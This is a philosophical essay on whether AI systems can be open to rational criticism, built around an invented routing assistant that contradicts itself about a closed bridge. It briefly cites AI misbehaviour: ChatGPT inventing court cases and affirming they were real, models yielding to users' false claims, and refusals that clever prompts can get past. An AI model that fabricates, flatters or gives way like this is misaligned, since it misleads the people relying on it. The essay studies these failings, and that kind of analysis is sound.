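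None of these experiments included fine-tuning for truthfulness, the step that matters most to Hofweber and colleagues. A more direct test would train several models on text with known contradictions, fine-tune some of them to give true answers on a few subjects, and compare how coherent all the models are on other subjects. If the fine-tuned models were more coherent, that would suggest they had acquired something like a general aim of truth, not just better answers to familiar questions.

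### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Hofweber and colleagues argued in 2024 that norms on belief change did not yet apply to language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or hearing from others, but the researchers found it unclear what could count as evidence for a model. Engineers can change a model's beliefs by editing its weights, but this is more like operating on someone's brain than persuading them, because the model isn't responding to reasons. Norms on beliefs held at the same time would still apply after such an edit, just as a person left with contradictory beliefs by brain surgery would still have reason to resolve the contradiction.

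The point about editing is convincing, and Hase and colleagues support it further. They note that pre-training and fine-tuning on human ratings both use fixed datasets, so neither requires a model to take in new facts over time. The model may therefore never have learned a process of belief revision that a small adjustment to its weights could trigger. This could explain why the edited model could name Grace Stone Coates's new university but drew no conclusion from it.

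The claim about evidence is harder to defend, especially for agents in 2026. An agent can read notices, consult a live map, run a test and store notes about the result without anyone changing its weights. The information it receives depends on the state of the world at the time. If the notice is evidence for a human dispatcher, anyone who denies that it is evidence for the assistant needs a reason other than that the assistant cannot see.

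Text in the context might affect what a model writes without the model treating it as evidence. For example, a request for a story about an open bridge would affect the output without being evidence that any bridge is open. A system that treats text as evidence should give more weight to reliable sources, and there are signs that models do. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that a false claim influenced models more when it was attributed to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post. Hase and colleagues point to similar findings for fine-tuning, where models sometimes learn more from data that has proved informative. They also note that models often judge trustworthiness by poor signs.

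Betz and Richardson found that even changes to the weights can resemble rational belief revision under some conditions. They trained models on a statement that contradicted what the models had learned earlier. Models that also kept training on texts they had written came to accept the statement and adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, though Betz and Richardson call them, at most, "noisy Bayesian agents". Models trained on the new statement alone also accepted it but became highly incoherent.

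A norm on belief change can be hard to apply even when it clearly applies. Hase and colleagues point out that two people with different background beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They also ask what someone should conclude from learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, which might be the United States, Canada or somewhere else. Similarly, if the notice said that the bridge was closed and a live map showed traffic moving across it, the assistant might reasonably trust either one, depending on how often it believed each was out of date.

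In the invented case, the assistant had no new evidence about the bridge when it planned the route. If the assistant has beliefs, and the same believer lasts through the conversation, switching from "closed" to "open" would break a norm on belief change. If it had planned the route in a new context without the notice, there would have been no switch. Stored notes are an intermediate case. An agent that reads its own note from last week has to judge whether the note is still true, like a person reading an old diary.

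### Whether some inconsistency is desirable

Keeping beliefs coherent takes effort that an agent also needs for other things. Hase and colleagues observe that people think about a puzzling observation for a while and then get on with their lives, without working out all of its consequences. This is usually sensible, since an agent that checked every stored belief against every new notice would never deliver anything. The need to limit effort is a good defence for overlooking remote consequences, but a weak one for the assistant, which only had to compare its route with one sentence in the same conversation.

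Insisting on coherence can also spread a mistake. Queloz describes a principle named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. Suppose that the bridge is closed and the depot is in the north. Then it is true that either the bridge is closed or the depot is not in the north, because the first part is true. Someone who now wrongly accepts that the bridge is open, but keeps the either-or claim, has to conclude that the depot is not in the north. One false belief could overturn any true belief in this way. A careful reasoner would avoid this by dropping the either-or claim, since the closure was the only reason to believe it. The principle therefore shows that restoring coherence in the wrong way can replace true beliefs with false ones, but it doesn't count against coherence itself.

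Queloz is mainly concerned with values. Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that it is east of Prague must have made a mistake. But someone may believe that they ought to tell a friend the truth, because honesty matters, and also that they ought not to, because kindness matters. According to value pluralists, who think that there are several basic values, which can conflict, neither belief need be mistaken. Even after deciding, the person still feels the losing consideration as regret. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to Queloz that models' trouble with values is a symptom of a deeper problem, because their design takes no account of how truths fit together in any domain.

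Pluralism is compatible with a ban on contradictory beliefs. "Honesty counts in favour of telling" and "kindness counts against telling" can both be true. Someone contradicts themselves only if they believe both that they ought to tell, all things considered, and that they have no such obligation. Pluralism gives us a reason not to force moral beliefs into a single system, but beliefs can be consistent without forming one.

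In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that a language model should sometimes be inconsistent in each of these ways. They recommend treating consistency as a norm that other considerations can outweigh. A model could depart from it if it had a recognisable moral or contextual reason and made that reason clear. They also criticise tests that treat every moral inconsistency as a fault.

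*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example in which a model treated equal distribution among an organisation's branches as a strict obligation. In another reply, the model said that favouring the busier branches, at the expense of equal access, might be justified by the benefits. The replies changed with what the prompts emphasised. If the circumstances differed, the model could have explained why equality mattered more in one case. But if the obligation was strict, no benefits should have outweighed it. By Stenseke and colleagues' standard, the change of view might be acceptable, but only if the model gave a reason for it.

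*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi 2026) also defends some sensitivity to context. The paper warns against "coherence bias", by which Loi means marking down an argument because it doesn't fit its supposed source, not preferring consistent beliefs. For example, GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security at 0.64 on average when Loi attributed it to College Republicans, but at 0.36 when Loi attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For an argument about civil rights, switching between these sources made almost no difference.

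Loi found that another model, Claude Sonnet 4, endorsed opposite principles in different conversations. In one it said that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it, and in another that it is important to consider the source. Loi thinks each principle is right in some circumstances. The author of a mathematical proof doesn't matter, because anyone can check the proof, but the source of a claim matters when nobody can check it directly. Once we add these conditions, the principles no longer conflict. Loi therefore recommends explicit rules about when sources should count. These rules would let a system treat sources differently in different cases, which a cruder test would count as inconsistent, but Loi also wants the system's judgements to stay the same when only the framing of a question changes.

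Loi's proposal doesn't depend on AI systems having beliefs. Loi judges ways of handling claims by whether people who wanted to find things out together could reasonably reject them. A dispatcher could reasonably reject a policy of reporting closures and then ignoring them without explanation, whether or not the assistant believes anything. That would give the firm a reason to demand consistency from the assistant, but as a standard for how it should treat the people who rely on it. Violating that standard would not by itself show that the assistant is irrational.

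These defences of inconsistency offer the assistant little help, because whether a bridge is closed is not a matter of competing values. A good reason could still have made its route acceptable. If the van had been carrying urgent medical supplies and the notice had allowed emergency deliveries to cross, the assistant could have said so, and its answer and route would have been consistent.

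## What it takes to be open to rational criticism

A manager who hears that the van is stuck at the barrier could complain that the route was wrong, that the assistant is malfunctioning, that it is irrational, or that it is to blame. These complaints presuppose different things, though people often treat them as the same.

The manager needs only a standard for routes to call this one wrong, such as that vans must be able to drive it. A printed map can be wrong in this sense. To say that the assistant is malfunctioning, the manager also needs a view about how it is supposed to work, because a navigation unit that correctly follows an outdated map gives wrong routes while working as designed. *Agency and Architectural Limits* describes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked whether the decisions were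 real, ChatGPT replied that they were. According to the paper, this was not a malfunction, because ChatGPT produced the kind of confident, helpful text that its training had rewarded. But if training can make truth part of a model's function, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, inventing court decisions could be a malfunction.

Calling a system irrational presupposes that it has attitudes and that some norm governs how they fit together or respond to evidence. The system's output doesn't have to be wrong. Suppose the closure notice was a hoax and the van crosses the bridge without trouble. If the assistant believed the bridge was closed and sent the van over it anyway, the assistant was irrational even though the route was good.

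Blaming an assistant presupposes that the failing is its own, that it has no excuse, and that some reaction beyond correcting it, such as resentment, is appropriate. A human dispatcher who had been awake for thirty hours might be irrational without being to blame. If the dispatcher sent the van to the barrier to annoy the driver, they would be to blame, but they might still be rational.

### The argument from criticism

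"But you just told me it was closed!" seems to demand more than tidier beliefs. Benjamin Kiesewetter tries to explain what it demands in *Rationality, Reasons, and Criticism*, a chapter of his book *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who is irrational is criticisable for it.
2. People are criticisable only if they have violated a decisive reason, meaning a reason strong enough to settle what they ought to do or believe.
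3. Therefore, anyone who is irrational has violated a decisive reason.

If this is right, there is always decisive reason to be rational. Kiesewetter thinks that anyone who denies this must hold that our ordinary charges of irrationality rest on a mistake.

The second premise is more controversial, and he defends it against three other accounts of what makes people criticisable. On one account, people are criticisable when they violate a subjective "ought", which requires them to do whatever their own beliefs recommend. This is too lenient on some people. An assistant that read the notice and obstinately still believed the bridge was open would satisfy its subjective "ought" by sending the van across.

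On another account, irrational people are criticisable because their minds are malfunctioning. But we don't criticise people for having a weak heart, and it's unclear why a malfunction in the mind should be different. The account would also make it too easy to criticise machines, since a navigation unit with a faulty memory chip would be as open to criticism as a dispatcher.

The last account treats irrationality as a lack of virtue, a failure to think as an excellent thinker would. But people can fall short of excellence without being open to criticism. A dispatcher who takes a minute longer to find a detour than the best dispatcher in the city has done nothing wrong. A defender of this account could say that only serious shortfalls count, but would then need to explain which ones are serious. Kiesewetter could answer that they are the ones in which someone ignores decisive reasons.

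### Which reasons count

In *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter holds that the reasons that matter for rationality are the ones a person's evidence provides. Worsnip (2018) illustrates this with a drink in a review of the book. Suppose a glass seems to contain gin and tonic but actually contains petrol, and nobody could tell. There is a strong reason not to drink it, but drinking it isn't irrational. Now suppose the evidence strongly suggests petrol, but the drinker obstinately believes it is gin. Drinking it is then irrational, even though it fits the drinker's beliefs.

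This limits when we can criticise the assistant. The firm's software may never have copied the notice into the context where the assistant planned the route. If the assistant also had no other sign of a closure, its evidence gave it no reason to avoid the bridge, so the route would be wrong but not irrational.

Kiesewetter also uses these reasons to explain why contradictory beliefs are irrational. If the notice is good evidence, an assistant that believes the bridge is open is ignoring it. If the notice is poor evidence and the assistant has no other evidence, it has no support for believing the bridge is closed. An assistant that believes both therefore has at least one belief that its evidence doesn't support, and we can know this without judging how good the notice is.

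Worsnip objects that incoherent attitudes don't always guarantee such a failure, because evidence may leave latitude. Suppose it permits any credence from 0.64 to 0.65 that the bridge is closed, and so any credence from 0.35 to 0.36 that it isn't. Credences of 0.64 and 0.35 are then each permissible, but they add up to 0.99 instead of 1. Few people would criticise anyone for a discrepancy of 0.01, but more latitude would allow larger ones. If the evidence permitted anything from 0.5 to 0.8, credences of 0.5 and 0.2 would each be permissible but add up to only 0.7. Kiesewetter could reply that evidence never leaves latitude on questions that matter to us, but Worsnip points out that this would need a substantial argument.

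Clayton Littlejohn raises a different problem in another review of *The Normativity of Rationality*. Agnes knows that a child is struggling to swim. Inge falsely believes the same thing, because everything looks to her as it does to Agnes. If both did nothing, they would seem equally open to criticism, although only Agnes would be ignoring a child in danger. Kiesewetter answers that Inge has a "backup" reason, namely that a child appears to be drowning.

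Schmidt (2019), also reviewing *The Normativity of Rationality*, doubts that backup reasons are always strong enough. If you know that one of your children is drowning but only have evidence that the other probably is, you have more reason to save the first. Littlejohn suggests weakening the premise instead, so that people are criticisable only if they, or someone to whom everything would seem the same, have violated a decisive reason. Under either version of the premise, we could criticise an assistant that ignored a convincing hoax notice.

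### Whether incoherence is a fault in itself

For Kiesewetter, a contradiction is a sign that someone has ignored a reason. John Broome denies that being rational is the same as responding correctly to reasons, partly because of cases like that of a fish that looks and smells good but contains undetected salmonella. Eating the fish is rational, although there is a decisive reason not to. Kiesewetter would reply that the salmonella isn't among the diner's available reasons.

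Broome instead takes rationality to consist in coherence. Kiesewetter notes in a review of Worsnip's 2021 book *Fitting Things Together* that this leaves open whether we have any reason to be rational. Niko Kolodny has argued that we have no reason to avoid incoherence as such. When the dispatcher points out the contradiction, the assistant should look at the notice again. It doesn't need the further reason that its beliefs would then be consistent. If consistency were all that mattered, it could just as well decide that the bridge was open. Kolodny thinks the pressure we seem to feel to be coherent really comes from the reasons we already believe we have.

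Worsnip replies that there are two separate ways of being irrational. Tim and Tom both believe, against all their evidence, that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tim concludes that he can fly, while Tom believes that he can't. Tim has more beliefs that go against his evidence, but only Tom contradicts himself. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that Tom's irrationality can't be explained as a failure to respond to reasons of any kind. On Worsnip's view, the coherence of our attitudes gives us reasons to deliberate in certain ways, for instance to treat "closed and open" as a conclusion we may not reach.

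On this view, people risk being open to criticism for too much. A review of *Fitting Things Together* points out that Worsnip's account seems to imply that someone is incoherent whenever they fail to draw a conclusion from two of their beliefs, even if they never bring those beliefs to mind. Suppose the assistant believes that the bridge is closed, and that if it is closed, the café beside it will have a quiet morning. It would be odd to criticise the assistant for never concluding that the café will have a quiet morning.

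If Worsnip is right, a dispatcher who hasn't seen the notice can object to the contradiction itself. On Kolodny's view, pointing out the contradiction is useful mainly because it prompts the assistant to look at its reasons again. On both views, the critic is addressing something that can take a reason into account.

### Answering for what one did not choose

People can be rationally criticised for their beliefs even though they don't choose most of them. Someone who reads that a bridge is closed comes to believe it, and couldn't decide to believe the opposite for a reward. So criticising the assistant isn't unfair merely because it didn't choose its training or what it concluded from the notice.

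T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi argue that we are answerable for our attitudes, whether or not we chose them, because they reflect our assessment of reasons. Smith gives the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend can reasonably object, because what we remember often reflects what we think is important. Hieronymi emphasises that to believe something is to have settled the question of whether it is so. We can therefore ask a believer for reasons that bear on that question. We ask for such reasons when we ask someone why they think the bridge is closed, but only for a cause when we ask why they have a headache.

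On this account, the assistant is answerable for the route only if the route reflects its own assessment of reasons. It would if the assistant had considered the notice and judged it out of date. If the assistant simply copied what a mapping tool returned, the route itself reflects no view about the bridge. The dispatcher could still object that the assistant should have checked, if its failure to check reflected a view about what needed checking.

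Asking the assistant to explain itself may not reveal which of these happened. Freedman and Toni's experiment suggests that models can only partly report what drives their choices. This makes it harder to find out what the assistant's reasons were, but it doesn't undermine answerability, because we hold people answerable even though they also misreport why they believe things.

An attitude can also conflict with its holder's own judgement, which is a harder problem. Someone may sincerely say that spiders are harmless and still be terrified of them. Scanlon counts failing to conform to one's own judgement about reasons as the clearest kind of irrationality, so such cases should be open to criticism. A defender of answerability can say that the fear still treats spiders as dangerous, so its holder is answerable for it. Similarly, the assistant's route treats the bridge as open. But so does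 the navigation unit's route, and there is no point in asking the unit for its reasons. If the assistant is different, it must be because reasons could have changed its route.

### Epistemic blame

"Epistemic blame" is blame for someone's failings as a thinker, as opposed to the harm they cause. Some philosophers doubt that it exists. We resent people who lie to us or hurt us, but resentment seems out of place when someone has only reasoned badly.

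Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen describes someone who has excellent evidence that the number of dust specks on a desk is even, but doesn't bother to form the belief. Nobody would criticise this person. Radical pragmatists conclude that evidence alone never gives anyone a reason to believe anything, and that we also need a practical reason to care about the question. This threatens Kiesewetter's argument, which would then show only that irrational people violate practical reasons. One could reply that we don't have to form every belief our evidence supports, but mustn't form beliefs that it doesn't support. Pragmatists answer with an equally trivial example of a groundless belief, such as one about where a film star was yesterday, that will never affect anything.

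A closed bridge matters to a courier firm, so even a pragmatist could criticise a dispatcher who ignored the notice. But the pragmatist would be objecting to the late parcel, and that objection wouldn't apply to a contradiction with no practical consequences.

Others argue that epistemic blame doesn't require resentment. Cameron Boult and Antti Kauppinen have proposed that it can consist in a loss of trust. If a colleague keeps repeating rumours as facts, you may stop taking their word for things, without feeling angry. But losing trust isn't always blame, since we also stop relying on a broken thermometer. A loss of trust is a form of blame only if it changes a relationship in which we expected the other party to take care over what they believed and said.

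The manager's loss of trust in the assistant could be of either kind. If trust returns only after engineers have changed the software, the manager seems to be treating the assistant like the thermometer. If the assistant can regain trust by recognising its mistake and taking more care, the manager has more reason to treat it like the colleague. An apology would be weak evidence that the assistant has recognised its mistake, since developers could train a model to apologise for everything. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) also notes in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that language models often answer complaints about bad mistakes with something like "That's an excellent observation", as if the user had made an interesting new point.

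Rational criticism requires less than blame does. A dispatcher can object when an AI assistant contradicts itself and expect it to reconsider, without feeling resentment regardless of how it responds.

### Five conditions for an AI system

The assistant is open to rational criticism for its answer and its route only if all of the following hold:

1. **One believer.** The same believer gave the answer and planned the route.
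2. **Real beliefs.** The states behind the answer and the route are attitudes that norms of rationality can govern.
3. **An applicable norm.** Some norm requires those attitudes to fit together or to follow the evidence.
4. **Access to the reasons.** The notice, or some other evidence of the closure, was available to the assistant while it planned.
5. **A capacity to respond to the reasons.** Evidence or an objection can change what the assistant believes and does because of what it supports, and not just because it is more input.

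Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would deny that the assistant meets the second condition until it is shown to be conscious. For anyone with a less demanding account of belief, the first four conditions could all hold if the dispatcher made both requests in one conversation, with the notice in the context throughout. The fifth is what the navigation unit most clearly lacks, since no objection from the driver will change its route. (Whether the assistant must also have been able to avoid this particular contradiction is a further question, about whether "ought" implies "can".)

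### Testing for a capacity to respond

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to test for this capacity without first finding beliefs inside a system. He argues that a system is accountable for violating a norm only if it is committed to that norm, and that commitment is more than a habit of complying. For example, people can be committed to doing more about climate change while admitting they do too little. They accept criticism and try to do better. A system that complies by luck, without such a commitment, deserves no praise for complying.

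He tests for what he calls a meta-reflective capacity, the ability to keep doing as well as possible by changing one's approach when one's limitations change. The experimenter picks a goal, identifies something that limits how well the system achieves it, and tightens or loosens that limit. If the system still does as well as anything with the new limitations could, it passes for that change. A system can have the capacity for some changes and not others.

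To test the assistant, the firm could bury the notice under two hundred later messages. An assistant with the capacity might start rereading the notices before planning each route, while one without it would keep sending vans to closed roads. The firm could then make the task easier by supplying a searchable list of closures, and see whether the assistant used it.

Fleig-Goldstein compares the strength of commitments by the conditions under which they fail. If one vegan would eat meat only when starving, and another would eat it when starving or to be polite, the first has the stronger commitment. If one would eat meat only when starving and the other only to be polite, the test wouldn't rank them.

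The reason for a failure also matters. Fleig-Goldstein describes three drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. One is distracted by another car overtaking dangerously, which is an excuse. Another is upset about work, and deserves a ticket but can keep the licence. A third is drunk and does the same thing twice more. This driver should lose the licence, because the failures cast doubt on whether the driver is competent at all. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that the main difference is how much someone can be expected to improve. By the same reasoning, if the assistant kept sending vans over the bridge however often the dispatcher objected, the failures would suggest that it couldn't respond to objections. It would then become less open to criticism, although the firm could still stop using it.

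His evidence that language models have some of this capacity includes an arithmetic test. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 often agreed, while the later GPT-4 kept answering 6. He also describes image generators that apologised for drawing an elephant in a room that was supposed to have none, and then drew another. These are a few examples from old models, so they are more useful as illustrations of the test than as evidence about current systems.

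The arithmetic example also shows why it isn't enough for a system to accept correction. The dispatcher should try a true objection, "But you just told me it was closed!", and on another occasion an unsupported false one, such as "You're wrong, it's open." An assistant that responds to reasons should change its route after the first and keep its answer after the second, or at least ask what the dispatcher knows. An assistant that merely defers to people would accept both objections.

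Fleig-Goldstein claims that passing such a test proves that a limited commitment exists, because he takes the capacity being tested to be sufficient for one. The proof depends on that assumption, which also covers some unlikely cases. He accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it fetched bread when it ran out and ordered more when there was none in the house. He would even say something similar of a stream that flows around obstacles. He doesn't think that either is responsible for anything. To be responsible, the assistant would need a sufficiently strong commitment to norms of rationality, and he thinks that society has to decide what counts as strong enough, much as it decides when people may drive.

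It is also hard to establish that a system is doing as well as possible. Nobody knows the best way for a language model with a given memory limit to keep track of road closures. In practice, the firm could only find out whether the assistant adapted sensibly. If it did, that would support the fifth condition but not prove it.

### The case that optimised systems cannot respond to norms

*Agency and Architectural Limits* reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that no amount of testing or further training could show that a language model responds to norms, because of how developers build such models. On its account, a system that responds to norms needs limits it can't trade for anything else, and an alarm that stops it before it crosses one, without weighing the costs and benefits of stopping. In the paper's example, an autopilot that receives contradictory readings in a storm goes on calculating,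 while a human pilot stops relying on the instruments because continuing to rely on them would be impermissible.

Training on human ratings supposedly rules out fixed limits because it combines everything the raters value into one score. Suppose accuracy adds 100 points. A system that maximises the score will give up accuracy to gain 101 points for pleasing the user. The paper argues that the system can't really stop either, since even a refusal is just the output with the highest score.

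Like the redescription fallacy, the argument moves too quickly from how developers train a model to how the trained model works. The assistant doesn't normally calculate the score while planning a route. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, the number of descendants, yet it produced people who treat some acts as out of the question. Training on one score might not produce anything similar, but showing that would require studying the trained system.

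The claim about stopping has a similar weakness. Suppose the assistant writes, "I can't send a van this way because the bridge is closed", and ends its reply. That reason could still have affected its stopping, even though it selected likely tokens.

According to the paper, observers can show that a system lacks the required alarm but can never confirm that it has one. This makes it hard to see how we could know that a human dispatcher has one, except by assuming that other people are like ourselves. The paper's evidence that models lack the alarm includes their tendency to agree with users' false statements and to make things up when they don't know the answer, but people also do both.

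The two papers also disagree about what a commitment must withstand. On the stricter view, a limit that gives way under enough pressure does not count as a limit. Fleig-Goldstein would call it a commitment that holds within bounds. This suits rational criticism better, because a dispatcher who would say anything under torture can still be criticised for contradicting himself in his ordinary work. The stricter view does give the firm a good reason not to rely on the assistant's refusals, since a cleverly worded prompt can often get past refusals learned in training.

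If the assistant changed its route after the true objection, kept its answer after the false one, and did the same for other closures, the firm would have good evidence that the assistant could respond to reasons within a conversation. That evidence might not apply to a new conversation with no record of the objection, where the assistant could make the same mistake about the next closed bridge. A human dispatcher who repeated the mistake would be open to more serious criticism, but the assistant may have had nothing to learn from.

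## Whether a rational "ought" implies "can"

Suppose a head injury has left Rosa, a human dispatcher, unable to stop believing that the bridge is open. She reads the closure notice, finds it convincing and also comes to believe that the bridge is closed. A coherence norm forbids holding both beliefs. But many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people have no obligation to do what they cannot do. If this principle applies to norms of rationality, Rosa's inability may cancel the requirement. Alternatively, her inability may only excuse her for violating the requirement, or it may make no difference.

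### Which "ought" and which "can"

Inability often seems to free people from obligations. In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) describes Aurelia, who sees a man drowning but can't save him because sharks would attack her first. It seems wrong to say that she ought to rescue him. Deliberating about the impossible also seems pointless. A sailor who can't steer while a gale drives her boat onto the French coast can't sensibly ask whether to land in France. But neither example settles whether inability removes the obligation. Aurelia would be just as blameless if she still had an obligation to rescue the man but had a perfect excuse for not doing so.

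*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a version of the principle on which anyone who has an obligation at a given time to do something has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability means having the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation where one can use them, so a strong chess player has no opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play. Reluctance doesn't count as inability, so a person who can't bring themselves to reach into a cesspool for their wallet is still able to do it.

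Vranas argues for this version in three steps: an obligation to do something corresponds to a reason to do it; people have reasons to do only what is a potential action of theirs; and a potential action is, by definition, one they can perform. The second step is the most controversial, and the parallel claim about beliefs, that people have reasons to believe only what they are able to believe, is harder to accept. The notice seems to give Rosa as good a reason to stop believing that the bridge is open as it gives anyone else.

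Obligations also begin and end at particular times. In one of Vranas's examples, a student promises to hand in a paper by 9 a.m. but goes to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 she tells her professor that she can't hand in a paper and is therefore no longer obligated to. The professor objects that people could then escape any obligation by making themselves unable to meet it. Vranas thinks an obligation does end when someone becomes unable to meet it, and that new obligations usually replace it. This doesn't necessarily excuse the student, because she had the obligation the night before, when she could still have written the paper.

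In support, Vranas gives a case in which you have promised to return a friend's rare book by 9 a.m. but have lost it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get a chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would like nearly as much. You now have an obligation to buy it and hand it over. You don't have an obligation to hand over both copies, so your obligation to return the original must have ended before 9. An opponent could reply that you owe your friend the second copy only because you still owe them the original.

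Vranas's principle covers only obligations to *do* something, so it is unclear how it bears on belief. Vranas considers someone who hates the woman who saved their daughter's life, but ought to feel grateful to her. This person can't immediately replace hatred with gratitude, so the "ought" may mean that they should thank her and try to become grateful over time, or just that gratitude would be fitting. Likewise, "Rosa ought not to believe that the bridge is open" may mean that she should seek treatment, or that the belief doesn't fit her evidence. The second claim could be true even if she can't change the belief.

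### Control over belief

In 1988 William Alston used the principle to attack the whole idea that there are things people ought to believe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ought to believe something only if they have voluntary control over whether they believe it.
2. People have no such control over their beliefs.
3. Therefore, it is never true that people ought to believe something.

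If the argument works, it removes obligations of coherence for everyone, including people with no injury at all.

Some philosophers reply that beliefs are voluntary. McHugh (2012) argues in *Epistemic Deontology and Voluntariness* that this reply fails and is unnecessary. Others think that people control their beliefs in a weaker sense, by responding to evidence. Peels disputes this view in *Against Doxastic Compatibilism*.

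A more promising reply is to reject the first premise, as Chuard and Southwood (2009) do in *Epistemic norms without voluntary control*. "Ought" may imply "can" without implying "can at will". Most people can fall asleep, but not at will, and forming a belief is similar. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, discuss a version of the principle in which "can" means "is feasible". By that standard, most people can believe what they read in a clear notice.

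This answers Alston's argument, but some philosophers think the principle still conflicts with ordinary judgements about belief. A psychological disorder or a brain injury may leave someone unable to form a belief by any route, voluntary or not, and we still call the belief they have instead unjustified. If an unjustified belief is one a person ought not to have, then "ought" doesn't imply "can". To keep the principle, we would have to say either that calling a belief unjustified isn't a claim about what anyone ought to believe, or that it involves only a weak kind of "ought", like the "ought" of etiquette, which has no authority over people who don't care about the rules.

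### Beliefs that people cannot form

Mizrahi, in *Does ‘ought’ imply ‘can’ from an epistemic point of view?*, offers a counterexample to the claim that if someone ought to believe something, all things considered, then they have the opportunity and the specific ability to believe it. A specific ability is one that a person has in their present condition. For example, a kleptomaniac may have the general ability to refrain from stealing but lack the specific ability when in a department store with the goods in reach.

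Mizrahi's counterexample comes from the film *The Next Three Days*. A court convicts Lara of murder based on fingerprints, DNA, ballistics reports, an eyewitness and a clear motive. Her husband John knows all this but can't believe that she did it. The film hints that Lara is innocent, but Mizrahi asks us to suppose that she is guilty. John then ought to believe that she is a murderer, because the evidence supports it, but he can't.

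One might object that John just finds the truth hard to face, like someone who looks at the ruins of their house and says "I don't believe it". Mizrahi answers that the homeowner has no reason to doubt what they see, whereas John has known Lara for years and thinks her incapable of murder. One might then object that John's reasons for doubt remove his obligation. Mizrahi replies that the forensic evidence outweighs those reasons and that John gives them more weight than they deserve.

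The two replies don't fit together well. People often believe things they have some reason to doubt, so John's doubts don't show that he is unable to believe that Lara is guilty. If his only problem is that he weighs the evidence badly, he may be able to weigh it better. But if weighing it badly counts as an inability, almost everyone who reasons badly is unable to reason better at that moment. A defender of the principle could also use Vranas's definition and say that John has the ability, just as the person at the cesspool does.

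Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* discusses a clearer case of inability. People with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When they see proof that it is theirs, they make up elaborate stories about whose it is. Most of us would call their belief irrational, although in some sense they can't form the rational one. But Carr points out that in another sense they can, because they know what a limb is and what it is for something to be theirs, so they have everything they need to think "This is my limb".

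Mizrahi accepts that if someone implanted a belief in your brain and you completely lost the ability to withhold assent from it, you would have no obligation to withhold assent. By that standard, Rosa has no obligation to give up her belief either. Yet an injury that fixes a belief in place is much like the disorder Carr describes, and a person with that disorder still seems irrational. Our intuitions about such cases are too unsteady to show whether a rational "ought" implies "can".

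### Ideal and realistic standards

Ralph Wedgwood defends the principle for the "ought" of rationality by letting the meaning of "can" vary with the context in which we discuss a thinker. According to Hasan's review of Wedgwood's *The Value of Rationality*, when philosophers discuss ideal rationality, a way of thinking counts as available if it is possible at all, even if only for a being with unlimited memory. When they discuss real people, fewer ways of thinking count as available, so the requirements are weaker. Melis adds, in *How many normative notions of rationality?*, that Wedgwood considers a way of thinking rational if it is no more irrational than any available alternative. Rosa's beliefs are then irrational by the ideal standard, but whether they are irrational by a realistic one depends on which alternatives her injury has left her.

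This preserves the principle but makes it less useful as an excuse, because Rosa can appeal to it only after showing that her injury counts in the relevant context.

Bradley instead lets the meaning of "ought" vary. According to a popular theory in linguistics, what someone ought to do is what they do in the best of the possibilities under discussion. "Ought" then implies "can" in a conversation if the person can bring about all of those best possibilities. Bradley distinguishes three purposes for which people use "ought" and argues that the principle holds for only some of them.

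| Purpose of the "ought" | Does it imply "can"? | Example | What follows for Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an ideal | No | Teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if they are incompetent | She ought not to hold both beliefs |
| Deliberating or giving advice | Yes | At 8:57 there is no point in advising the student to hand in a paper by 9 | There is no point in advising her to do what her injury prevents |
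| Praising or blaming | Yes, unless the person is to blame for the inability | A student who had been in a coma would have an excuse, but one who went to the cinema doesn't | She has an excuse, unless the injury was her own fault |

Bradley applies this to Alston's argument. If people can't believe otherwise, advising them to may make no sense, but their beliefs can still fall short of an ideal.

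The account seems to imply that the professor and the student don't really disagree, since each is right in their own sense of "ought". One reply Bradley suggests is that they disagree about which possibilities the conversation should take seriously. That question matters because the professor is about to fail the student.

The ideal "ought" applies even to things that can't meet the ideal, such as a weak heart, so it can't support much criticism by itself. If Rosa is open to criticism, it is because she is answerable for her beliefs.

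On Carr's account, ideal and realistic standards rank states of mind from better to worse in the same way, but they hold different circumstances fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m., but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements are compatible because the second takes her lateness as given. Similarly, people ideally ought never to forget their evidence, but given that they have forgotten some, they ought to have credences that fit what they remember.

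It is hard to decide which limitations to take as given. People ordinarily make allowances for limited memory and slow calculation, but not for prejudice, delusion or overconfidence about one's own driving. Carr considers two explanations. The first is that a limitation is an excuse only if everyone has it, but many biases are as universal as forgetting. The second is that a limitation is no excuse if people can reduce it, but people can also improve their memory and logic. Carr concludes that where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention, or varies from one conversation to another. Some cases are still clear. Nobody expects an adult to see every consequence of arithmetic, but most people expect an adult to notice when two short statements about the same bridge contradict each other.

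Ordinary standards of rationality also make little allowance for individual ability. In ethics, obligations vary with ability, so a billionaire may have to give away sums that nobody else could. But we don't relax the standards of rationality for a conspiracy theorist who can't reason well. Carr's explanation is that we make such judgements to encourage people to form beliefs in ways that others can trust, and we couldn't agree on common standards if applying them meant examining each person's psychology. If this is right, we might call Rosa irrational because most dispatchers could give up a belief like hers, whether or not she can.

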